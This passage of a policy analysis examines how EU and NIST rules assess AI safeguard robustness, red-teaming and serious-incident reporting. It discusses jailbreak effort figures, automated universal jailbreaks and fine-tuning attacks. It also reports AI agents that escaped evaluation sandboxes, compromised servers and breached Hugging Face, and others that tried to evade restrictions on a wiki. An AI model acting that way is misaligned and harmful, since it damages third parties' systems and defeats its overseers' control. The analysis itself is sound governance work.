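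The formula works better for AISI's tests of agents, provided that nothing carries over from one run to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs of Zero Energy imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. GPT-5.5's result of zero in the supply-chain test is harder to interpret without the number of runs. If there were 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6%, close to the 6.3% that AISI recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol.

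### How long safeguards have held

Evaluators have also measured how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard. The clearest public figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing. A universal jailbreak is a general way around a model's safety rules, rather than a trick that works for one question. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

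AISI still found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also reported large differences in protection between systems, so a 40-fold improvement in one case does not mean that all developers have made similar progress.

The absolute cost was still low. If the earlier jailbreak took ten minutes, a 40-fold increase makes it just under seven hours. At €100 an hour for an expert, the cost rises from about €17 to about €670. This would deter a merely curious person, but not a criminal group with a budget. Someone who wants the answer to only one dangerous question may not need a universal jailbreak, so the figure could overstate the effort required.

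The Code's 20 business days would give testers as good as AISI's many times the several hours it took to find a universal jailbreak. If a signatory's team reported no jailbreak in that time, that would suggest either that the safeguards were much better than those AISI had tested by late 2025 or that the team was much worse than AISI's at attacking them. The AI Office would need to know who the testers were to tell which explanation was right.

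In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation can replace hours of scarce expert work with computing time, which an attacker can buy and run in parallel. AISI's 2025 figures for how long human experts took to find jailbreaks may therefore overstate the protection against a well-equipped attacker in late 2026, unless developers have strengthened their safeguards at least as quickly as attacks have improved.

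OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It bases this claim on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. The claim is plausible, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own product. The comparison would be more convincing if an independent team attacked both models with the same methods and time limit.

Chat-based testing is not enough for models with published weights. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers remove dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. Testers who only queried the models would have missed this weakness, which is a good reason for the Code to name fine-tuning attacks alongside jailbreaking.

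AISI's red-teamers also attack safeguards against the model itself. In July 2026, they described early lessons from testing AI companies' internal monitors and said that open problems remained. A filter's success against human jailbreakers does not show that a monitor will catch a misbehaving agent.

### Whether red-teaming can show that a safeguard works

One objection to the adversarial testing required by Article 55 is that it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. A successful attack proves a weakness, but when an attack fails, someone may still think of another that works.

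Developers partly accept this. In a September 2026 update to its GPT-6 Astra safety documentation, OpenAI clarified that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tells readers to interpret such results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. The passage is about alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but the same reasoning applies to jailbreak tests.

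A defender of red-teaming can reply that security testing is useful even though it rarely proves that a system has no weaknesses. Manufacturers rate a safe by how long it resists a skilled tester with tools, and the rating helps a shop decide what to keep inside. A red team can likewise report how much time, money and expertise a successful attack took. If the time rises from ten minutes to seven hours, fewer people will persist, and the provider has longer to notice a suspicious account and close it.

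The comparison with safes is imperfect because opening one safe does not open all the others. A universal jailbreak may take seven hours to find, but other people can then copy it in a few seconds. The difficulty of finding it protects the public only while the jailbreak stays secret, or if the provider fixes the weakness quickly after it spreads. A report on the effort an attack requires is therefore more informative if it also includes how fast the provider detected and repaired earlier weaknesses.

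The time one team takes can also overstate how long a model will withstand many attackers. Suppose a single attacker needs 100 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. If 50 people attack independently, the first success comes after two hours on average. A provider whose model has millions of users should therefore care much more about the fastest attacker than about the typical one.

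The reply still holds in part despite these problems. The effort an attack takes is good evidence for comparisons, such as whether a new version is harder to jailbreak than the last one, if the testers and conditions stay the same. It can also support a modest claim about a particular kind of attacker, for example that an amateur working for a weekend will probably fail. It is weak evidence of how well a safeguard will resist a new method, especially an automated one, and it cannot show that a safeguard is unbreakable.

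AISI has tried to connect test results with claims of this limited kind. In 2025, it proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse and published an example safety case for such safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This format makes it easier to see which step depends on a red team's result. If the provider's argument depends on attackers giving up after ten hours, and a red team succeeds in seven, the provider has to improve the safeguard or find another reason to think the model is safe.

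## How robust a safeguard must be

None of the three documents sets a numerical threshold for how robust a safeguard must be, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum effort for the attacker. If a red team reports that a skilled tester needed seven hours to get past a model's safeguards, the NIST Profile leaves each organisation to decide whether that is enough. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how far. The Code requires signatories to set their own criteria in advance and justify them to the AI Office.

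### Thresholds in the NIST Profile and the AI Act

The Profile relies on risk tolerance, which NIST's 2023 framework defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. In action GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that an organisation set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and check them when it makes a "go" or "no-go" decision on release. Under the Profile, the organisation chooses the thresholds, so a hospital could refuse to release a chatbot if one jailbreak attempt in 1,000 succeeded, while a games company could accept one in 20.

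Under GV-1.3-003, an organisation writes a test plan and a response policy before it develops a highly capable model. Under GV-1.3-007, it plans how to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". NIST's examples of such risk, in GV-1.3-006, are imminent significant impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and large-scale risks that could occur. These examples are hard to use as a test of a safeguard. Severe harm is easy to recognise once it is occurring, but by then the decision to release the model has already been made, and large-scale risks "could occur" with almost any advanced model.

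Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test a model using state-of-the-art methods, but it sets no such standard for how well the model's safeguards perform. It separately requires providers to mitigate systemic risks without saying by how much. On a literal reading, a provider that cut a risk by a tenth would have mitigated it. A court would probably expect more when the possible harm is greater, since Article 56 requires the measures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks.

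### What the Code means by "appropriate"

Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach.

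"Best practice" means whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time. A weak filter would therefore be best practice if all the providers accepted it as the best available. "State of the art" is more demanding than best practice and means the forefront of research, governance and technology.

Both of these terms compare a safeguard with other safeguards, whereas "appropriate" also concerns whether the safeguard achieves its purpose. The best filter anyone has built would be state of the art, but it might still be too weak to be appropriate for a model that can help design a virus. A simple word filter could be appropriate if it ruled out a small risk.

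Under Commitment 5, safety mitigations are meant to ensure that systemic risks are acceptable. "Sufficiently robust" therefore seems to mean robust enough to make the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.1 lets each signatory define what is acceptable.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to divide systemic risks into tiers, with no alternative for the four risks that every signatory must assess. The tiers must be measurable, describe what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a tier might begin where the model adds 10 percentage points to an untrained person's chance of passing a test of attack planning.

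The signatory writes the tiers into its Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. The Framework must also describe the mitigations that the signatory would need at each tier, but only at a high level. The Code requires a measurable threshold for when a model becomes dangerous, but a signatory could promise "enhanced safeguards" at that point without setting any target for how well they resist attack.

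Signatories must include a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and mitigations that attackers circumvent, deactivate or subvert. If a filter stops 99% of attacks in testing, a cautious signatory might base its decision on 95%, and so plan for 500 successful attacks out of 10,000 instead of 100. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but does not specify its size.

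Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. It must also act if the risks are likely to become unacceptable soon. A weak safeguard can therefore block a release if the signatory's own criteria are strict enough.

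Providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must define it in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this timing makes these criteria stricter because providers cannot adjust the level flexibly before a release. This is only partly right, because a signatory must have a confirmed Framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but Measure 1.3 allows later updates. If a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the signatory could try to move the tier. It would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The regulator would therefore see a change made for convenience, but the procedure does not rule one out.

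### A model too weak to help with a biological weapon

How strong a safeguard must be depends first on what the model could do without it. A model trained mainly to write software may be large enough to fall under the Code but poor at biology. The signatory that developed it must still assess the risk of biological weapons, because this is part of one of the four compulsory risks. It must also bring out the model's full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it on biology papers.

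Suppose the signatory uses the 10-point tier described above and runs a study in which 12 of 100 people with the model pass the planning test, compared with 11 of 100 people who have only a search engine. The measured benefit is one percentage point, but with groups this small, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is almost 10 points, which leaves no room for a safety margin. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the upper end would be about 4 points, and the signatory could much more easily argue that the model is below the tier.

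If that argument succeeds, the signatory may not need any safeguard against biological misuse, because Measure 1.2 requires mitigations in the full assessment only where the risks are not already acceptable. Even if anyone could jailbreak the model into giving its best advice on pathogens, the model could still satisfy the Code because the advice would be useless. This reasoning covers only biology. A model that writes software well may also be good at hacking, and would then need strong safeguards against that.

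### A capable model behind an API

A provider may have a model that is well above the biological tier when its safeguards are off, but keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send prompts to the model. The provider then has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level when people as capable as the likely misusers attack them. If the safeguards perform poorly, that would count heavily against release, because the model is too capable to be safe without them.

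The API gives the provider several ways to reach that level. Suppose 200 people a year seriously try to get help with a pathogen, each for up to 40 hours. Suppose also that a successful jailbreak takes 100 hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. About 66 of the 200 would succeed. If the provider also detects and bans attackers after 10 hours on average, the number falls to about 18. Fast detection can partly make up for a filter that is only moderately robust, although banned users may return under new names.

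These figures depend heavily on how long a jailbreak takes. If someone publishes a better method and the average time falls to 25 hours, about 57 people would succeed even with the bans, more than three times as many. A signatory that had planned for exactly 18 would have no margin for that increase.

The Code doesn't specify whether 18 is acceptable. After a successful jailbreak, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to build a weapon. The signatory would therefore have to estimate how many of the 18 could lead to serious harm and compare that estimate with its own criteria. Measure 3.4 allows it to express the estimate as a probability or just as a word such as "moderate". If it chooses a word, the AI Office will find it much harder to check whether the safeguards are strong enough.

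### The same model with downloadable weights

If a provider publishes a model's weights, its filters, account bans and refusal training no longer offer much protection. Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither affects copies that people have already downloaded.

The provider would have to test the model after running the fine-tuning attacks that likely misusers could carry out. If these attacks restored the dangerous capabilities, the risk would probably be unacceptable and the provider could not publish the weights. Measure 5.1 suggests holding back the weights at first and widening access gradually. This gives the provider time to learn how people misuse the hosted model, but it does not make the published version harder to fine-tune.

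The more promising argument is that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge because the developer filtered it out of the training data. The provider would need the same kind of evidence as for the weak model, but the evidence would have to cover far greater efforts to restore the knowledge. Almost anyone can restore it if doing so costs €300, but if it costs €200,000 and requires rare laboratory data, an amateur probably cannot, though a well-funded group might. AISI found that the effects of data filtering in protein models did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is a reason to test this directly. The safety margin should also be wider than for an API, since the provider cannot repair downloaded copies if fine-tuning later becomes cheaper.

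A provider might respond that publishing its model adds little risk because a comparable one is already available for download. Measure 3.1 lists other models' capabilities as useful information for the assessment. However, the Code concerns the risks "stemming from the model" and does not settle whether a provider can discount harm that someone could have done with a rival's model.

### Whether the drafters weakened the wording

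The Code went through several drafts. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), the independent experts who led the drafting, published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025, four months before the final version. The two versions differ on several points that affect how strong a safeguard has to be:

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
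| Risk tiers | At least one tier at which the risk is unacceptable | At least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, tendencies, harms, risk estimates or a combination | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
| Risk estimates | In numbers where possible and appropriate | In numbers, words or both |
| Safety margin | Best efforts to use numbers where possible | Appropriate to the risk |
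| Safety mitigations | Proportionate and state-of-the-art | Appropriate |
| Security of the weights | At least level SL3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND | A goal that the signatory sets, covering a defined minimum attacker |

Most of these changes give signatories more freedom. Commitment II.6 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required every safety mitigation to be state of the art, whereas the final Code moves this expectation to a recital and allows exceptions. The third draft also required a detailed description of when mitigations would foreseeably fail. Its preference for numbers in risk estimates and safety margins would have made it easier to compare safeguards across providers.

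The final text is stricter in other respects. It requires every tier's definition to include capability, which makes tiers somewhat easier to compare. It also expressly requires the safety margin to allow for attackers who circumvent safeguards, whereas the draft's measure on margins referred to general uncertainty in mitigation results. The changes in the table removed only one fixed level, SL3, which concerned the theft of weights rather than resistance to jailbreaks.

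The drafters had removed other fixed measures before March. The second draft required signatories to place their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale". Oliver and colleagues dropped this requirement because it conflicted with signatories' freedom to define tiers in different ways. They also removed the key performance indicators, numerical targets for complying with particular measures. One counted the engineering hours a provider spent drawing out a model's capabilities. The drafters considered it unsuitable for many providers and insufficient as evidence.

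The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised what was apparently the third draft of the Code. It said the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, and mentioned a narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers. It welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to avoid external assessment. The criticism supports the view that the Code became weaker overall, but the institute did not complain about a missing number.

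### Whether a standard without a number can be enforced

The argument that such a standard can't be enforced starts from the premise that a rule is enforceable only if two competent assessors would apply it in the same way. Suppose a red team finds one universal jailbreak in 20 days and the provider fixes it two days later. One assessor might call the safeguards sufficiently robust because the search took so long, and the other might disagree because it succeeded. Measure 5.1 has no criterion for deciding between them. If the AI Office cannot show that the safeguards are inadequate, the provider's own judgement stands.

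Providers have a commercial reason to judge leniently. CSET cited assessments that found almost no frontier AI companies had defined acceptable risk thresholds, and warned that commercial interests could make companies less cautious. Those assessments predate the Code, which CSET considers much more rigorous than existing practice. But a company that previously had no threshold might now set a lenient one.

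Regulators do, however, enforce open-ended standards. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires "appropriate" security measures that take account of the state of the art. In October 2020, while the GDPR still applied in the UK, the British regulator fined British Airways £20 million under it after attackers stole customers' data. The regulator could name common precautions that the airline had not taken, such as multi-factor authentication. The case offers less guidance on jailbreaks, because there are fewer settled precautions to compare a provider with. The fine also followed a breach, whereas a signatory has to decide before release whether its safeguards are sufficient.

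Fixed numbers have problems too. If the rule allowed success on no more than 1% of a public set of attacks, a provider could train its model to refuse those attacks and leave it open to others. Oliver and colleagues gave a similar reason for removing several performance indicators, which they considered "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet the target without achieving its purpose. The final Code still uses a number for encryption, giving at least 256-bit security as part of the protection for unreleased weights. Cryptographers can estimate the work needed to break such encryption by brute force, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for a jailbreak.

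A rule that sets how much attacker effort a safeguard must withstand would be harder to game than one based on a fixed set of prompts. For example, it might require that an independent team, free to choose its own methods, fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. The drafters' complaint about engineering hours applies less to this rule because the rule measures how well the safeguard held, not just how much work the provider did. A provider could still look for a weak team, so the rule would need to set a minimum skill level for the team.

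The number in this rule makes clear what assessors should measure, but two assessors could still disagree. Suppose equally skilled teams take 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. A team that works for 40 hours has a 67% chance of finding nothing, in which case the model passes. If two assessors each hire a separate team, there is a 44% chance that one passes the model and the other fails it. Consistent results would require several teams or a much longer test.

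Defenders of the Code can also point out that the AI Office reviews the standard each provider sets. The provider must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and the Office can reject that justification. Under the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET goes too far when it describes signing as bringing a "presumption of conformity". The Office also sees the Frameworks of all the signatories with models in the upper tier. If four providers test their filters against weeks of expert attack and a fifth allows two days for a model of similar ability, the comparison gives the Office a concrete reason to challenge the fifth. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because, as CSET complains, signatories only have to publish summaries under limited conditions.

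The AI Office therefore has a fairly strong case in extreme situations, such as when the provider of a dangerous model never tested its safeguards under attack. The argument about consistency is most convincing for the cases in between, where competent people disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough.

A signatory can make those cases clearer by setting its own measurable target for safeguards, since Measure 1.2 requires it to implement the measures in its Framework. Suppose it promises there that no independent team will find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours, and one finds it in 30. Two assessors would probably agree that the signatory has missed its target, but they might not agree if it had promised only "strong protections". Signatories therefore have a reason to stay vague about safeguards, even though they must be precise about capabilities. The AI Office could weaken this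 incentive through guidance, because signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with its guidance on the Act. For example, it could interpret "sufficiently robust" as requiring a measurable target for safeguards at each risk tier, and let providers propose the figure.

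## Incident reporting as evidence about robustness

Testing before release cannot rule out later failures of a safeguard. A provider that finds these failures and works out how they happened can repair the safeguard and correct its estimate of how robust the safeguard was. The AI Act and the Code require providers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents. The NIST Profile suggests similar steps.

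A lack of known incidents is good evidence of robustness only if the provider was looking hard for them. Suppose a provider notices one serious failure in five. If 13 occur in a year, the chance that it notices none is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%. If it then improves its monitoring, its incident count will probably rise even though its safeguards are no worse.

### Serious incidents and near misses

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that causes at least one of these outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

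- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident depends on the harm, not on whether a safeguard failed. A jailbreak that gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent is not a serious incident if they never use them, whereas bad medical advice that makes a user seriously ill probably is one, even without an attack on the model. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized.

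The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. An example would be the police arresting the person with the nerve-agent instructions before that person had made anything.

One of the Commission's two documents on serious incidents is draft guidance from September 2025 on Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. The draft (European Commission, 2025) expressly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models, but it is still a useful guide because both duties use the definition in Article 3(49). According to *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, by the law firm Hunton, an incident or malfunction may include a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. An ordinary robustness failure can therefore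 be a serious incident if it leads to one of the listed harms. For harm to property, Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, lists the permanence of the damage among the relevant factors.

The other document is a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission published it on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template helps a provider that has already decided to report, but deciding whether an event is serious enough to report is often harder.

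### The deadlines in Commitment 9

Article 55(1)(c) sets no fixed deadline and requires only that providers report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. Commitment 9 of the Code adds deadlines for an initial report, which run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report |
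| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Within 15 days |

The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

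The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the signatory's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A signatory that is slow to adopt these measures can therefore delay its final report for months.

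The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write malware that shut down a hospital's computers, the signatory would have to explain how the criminal got past the safeguards. The AI Office could compare this explanation with what the signatory claimed before release. For example, if the signatory had claimed a jailbreak would take an expert 200 hours, but an amateur found this one in three hours, the claim was probably wrong.

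One incident can refute a claim about robustness, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Commitment 9 does not require the signatory to report how many similar attacks the safeguard stopped, so two reported incidents could mean two successes in ten attempts or two in ten million.

An analysis also depends on surviving records. The Code's recital on incident reporting states that relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a signatory learns of an incident, so signatories need to keep track of it beforehand. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. The same recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

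### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it from the market. They must take into account example methods that include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments for reporting weaknesses) and searches of public forums and known malware. A signatory that offers its own chatbot must also monitor the model there. Commitment 9 also requires signatories to review police reports, news coverage, research papers and incident databases.

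These methods work best for hosted models. If a provider has published a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with their own copies and must rely mostly on forums, malware and reports from others.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This includes access to the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering), where available. The duty does not apply to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

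An evaluator who finds an embarrassing weakness might fear a lawsuit or a blocked account. Measure 3.5 forbids legal or technical retaliation for testing a model or publishing the findings, provided that the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully
- do not intentionally endanger public safety
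- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses

Under that procedure, the signatory can delay publication by up to 30 business days (about six weeks), or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A universal jailbreak that still works might qualify, so a provider that is slow to fix one could keep it from the public for longer.

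The ban on retaliation seems to protect only evaluators the signatory has selected for access. A researcher who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account has no clear protection under the Code, although the provider may need such people to find jailbreaks that it did not detect through its own monitoring.

### The Profile's incident actions

NIST's suggestions overlap with much of this. Under GV-4.3-002, an organisation sets the minimum contents of an incident report, such as the reporter, the system, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The suggested fields do not include which safeguard failed, so a company could fully record the consequences of a jailbreak without recording how it worked.

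Other actions partly fill this gap. The Profile suggests practising the response to harmful content and holding post-mortems to find the root causes of incidents (MG-4.2-002). It also suggests after-action reviews (GV-1.5-002 and MG-4.3-001), but these mainly examine how well the organisation responded. Under MG-2.3-001, response and recovery plans should allow for new and unexpected uses and include contact details for companies further along the value chain. A developer that discovers a working prompt injection, for example, could then quickly warn the companies whose products run on its model.

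NIST also suggests monitoring after deployment, particularly for confabulation, weapons and cyber risks (MG-4.1-002), and tracking errors, near misses and negative impacts (MG-4.3-002). The resulting log would be broader than the one a signatory needs under the Code, because it would include errors that could never have caused serious harm. But the organisation can keep the log internal. MG-4.3-003 suggests reporting incidents to authorities only where a law already requires it, such as the US rules on breaches of health data.

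Appendix A of the Profile, on incident disclosure, defines an incident more broadly than the AI Act does. Its definition includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property does not have to be serious to count. NIST wrote in 2024 that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, and that the operators of public databases decided case by case what to track. By July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

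### Failures without known harm

Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak online and 5,000 people use it in the two days before the provider blocks it. If nobody knows of any harm, there is no serious incident to report. The jailbreak is not clearly a near miss either, because one of the 5,000 may still be acting on the model's output. If someone dies as a result six months later, the ten-day reporting period starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement.

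The AI Office might also learn of the jailbreak through a change to the signatory's Framework. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate, for example because its safeguards have become materially less effective. If the signatory then changes the Framework, it must send the AI Office the new version with an explanation. The jailbreak may also require an update to the Model Report.

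If a red team gets past a safeguard in a sealed test environment and the dangerous output stays with the team, that is an evaluation result, not a serious incident or a near miss. The signatory has to take it into account when it assesses the risk. The distinction is sensible because providers would have a reason to test less if every successful attack by their own testers counted as an incident.

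The distinction is less clear when a model affects the outside world without causing obvious harm. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that some of these agents tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm and that no reporting deadline obviously applies to such a case.

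OpenAI filed an incident report anyway, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the Commission had received it. He would not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly. The Commission also told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

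### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off. The agents went looking for the answers online and broke into Hugging Face to find them. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The report gives these dates:

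- **Late May:** An internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Responders found that an internal software server had been compromised at administrator level, and took it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
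- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- **19 July:** A new alert at OpenAI led to an investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

Neither the Commission nor a court has publicly settled when the five-day limit began, so any starting date is an interpretation. The most natural one is 20 July, which would make the initial report due by 25 July. OpenAI knew about the breach by 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, but it says it had no sign of a link to its own agents even when the alert came on 19 July.

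The reporting deadline could also run from 5 July. The Code does not limit "serious cybersecurity breach" to breaches of other companies' systems, and OpenAI's agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. If that breach was serious enough, an initial report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could reply that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents were doing. The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company with poor internal communication would have more time to report.

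### Whether the attack was a serious incident

The attack fits poorly with the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and its customers' other models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Serious harm to property is therefore hard to establish if permanence matters, as it does in the Commission's draft guidance. The fundamental-rights category might apply if the agents obtained personal data in breach of EU data protection law, but OpenAI's description of "limited internal data" does not show whether they did.

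Commitment 9 expressly mentions cyberattacks, so the attack fits the Code much better. The wording of Measure 9.3 makes the five-day deadline depend on the breach itself, so a provider would have only a weak argument that the deadline is limited to cyberattacks that also cause one of the four harms in Article 3(49). That argument would rest on the Code's glossary, which gives priority to the Act's definitions, including its definition of "serious incident". A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could still rely on the Act's narrower definition.

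The attack also happened during testing, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. That exception does not clearly cover an accidental escape, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose.

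Other parts of the Act and the Code support reporting. Recital 115 of the Act refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and Commitment 9 of the Code covers the entire model lifecycle, including development before release. But neither a recital nor a voluntary code can override an exemption in the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if it was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for that model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

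The German think tank cep has asked the Commission to clarify how the rules treat incidents that occur before release. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in normal operation.

### Whether OpenAI reported it

At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have told the Commission about the attack by 21 July, well within five days of finding the evidence.

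The officials described a briefing, however, and although the Commission publicly confirmed a formal report for the German wiki, it has not done so for the attack. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, which could mean either a briefing or a formal report. By mid-October, the AI Office had judged the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Early notice let the Commission ask questions, but it did not replace the detailed information that Commitment 9 requires.

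The attack is weak evidence about the safeguards that OpenAI's customers face, because they were not in use during it. OpenAI says the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these checks itself after the attack, so they need outside confirmation. The attack is much stronger evidence that OpenAI's containment was inadequate. A root-cause analysis under the Code would have to cover both the technical faults and the June decision to let the evaluation continue, because the Code counts governance measures as mitigations.

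### Failures the AI Office may not hear about

Since the Act requires a report only when serious harm occurs, the AI Office could remain unaware of most safeguard failures. Suppose people bypass a model's safeguards 10,000 times a year to get dangerous information, and one bypass in 5,000 leads to serious harm. The AI Office would expect two reports a year. If the number of bypasses doubled, it would expect four, but without any increase it would still receive four or more in about one year in seven by chance. The doubling would be much easier to notice if the AI Office could see the number of bypasses.

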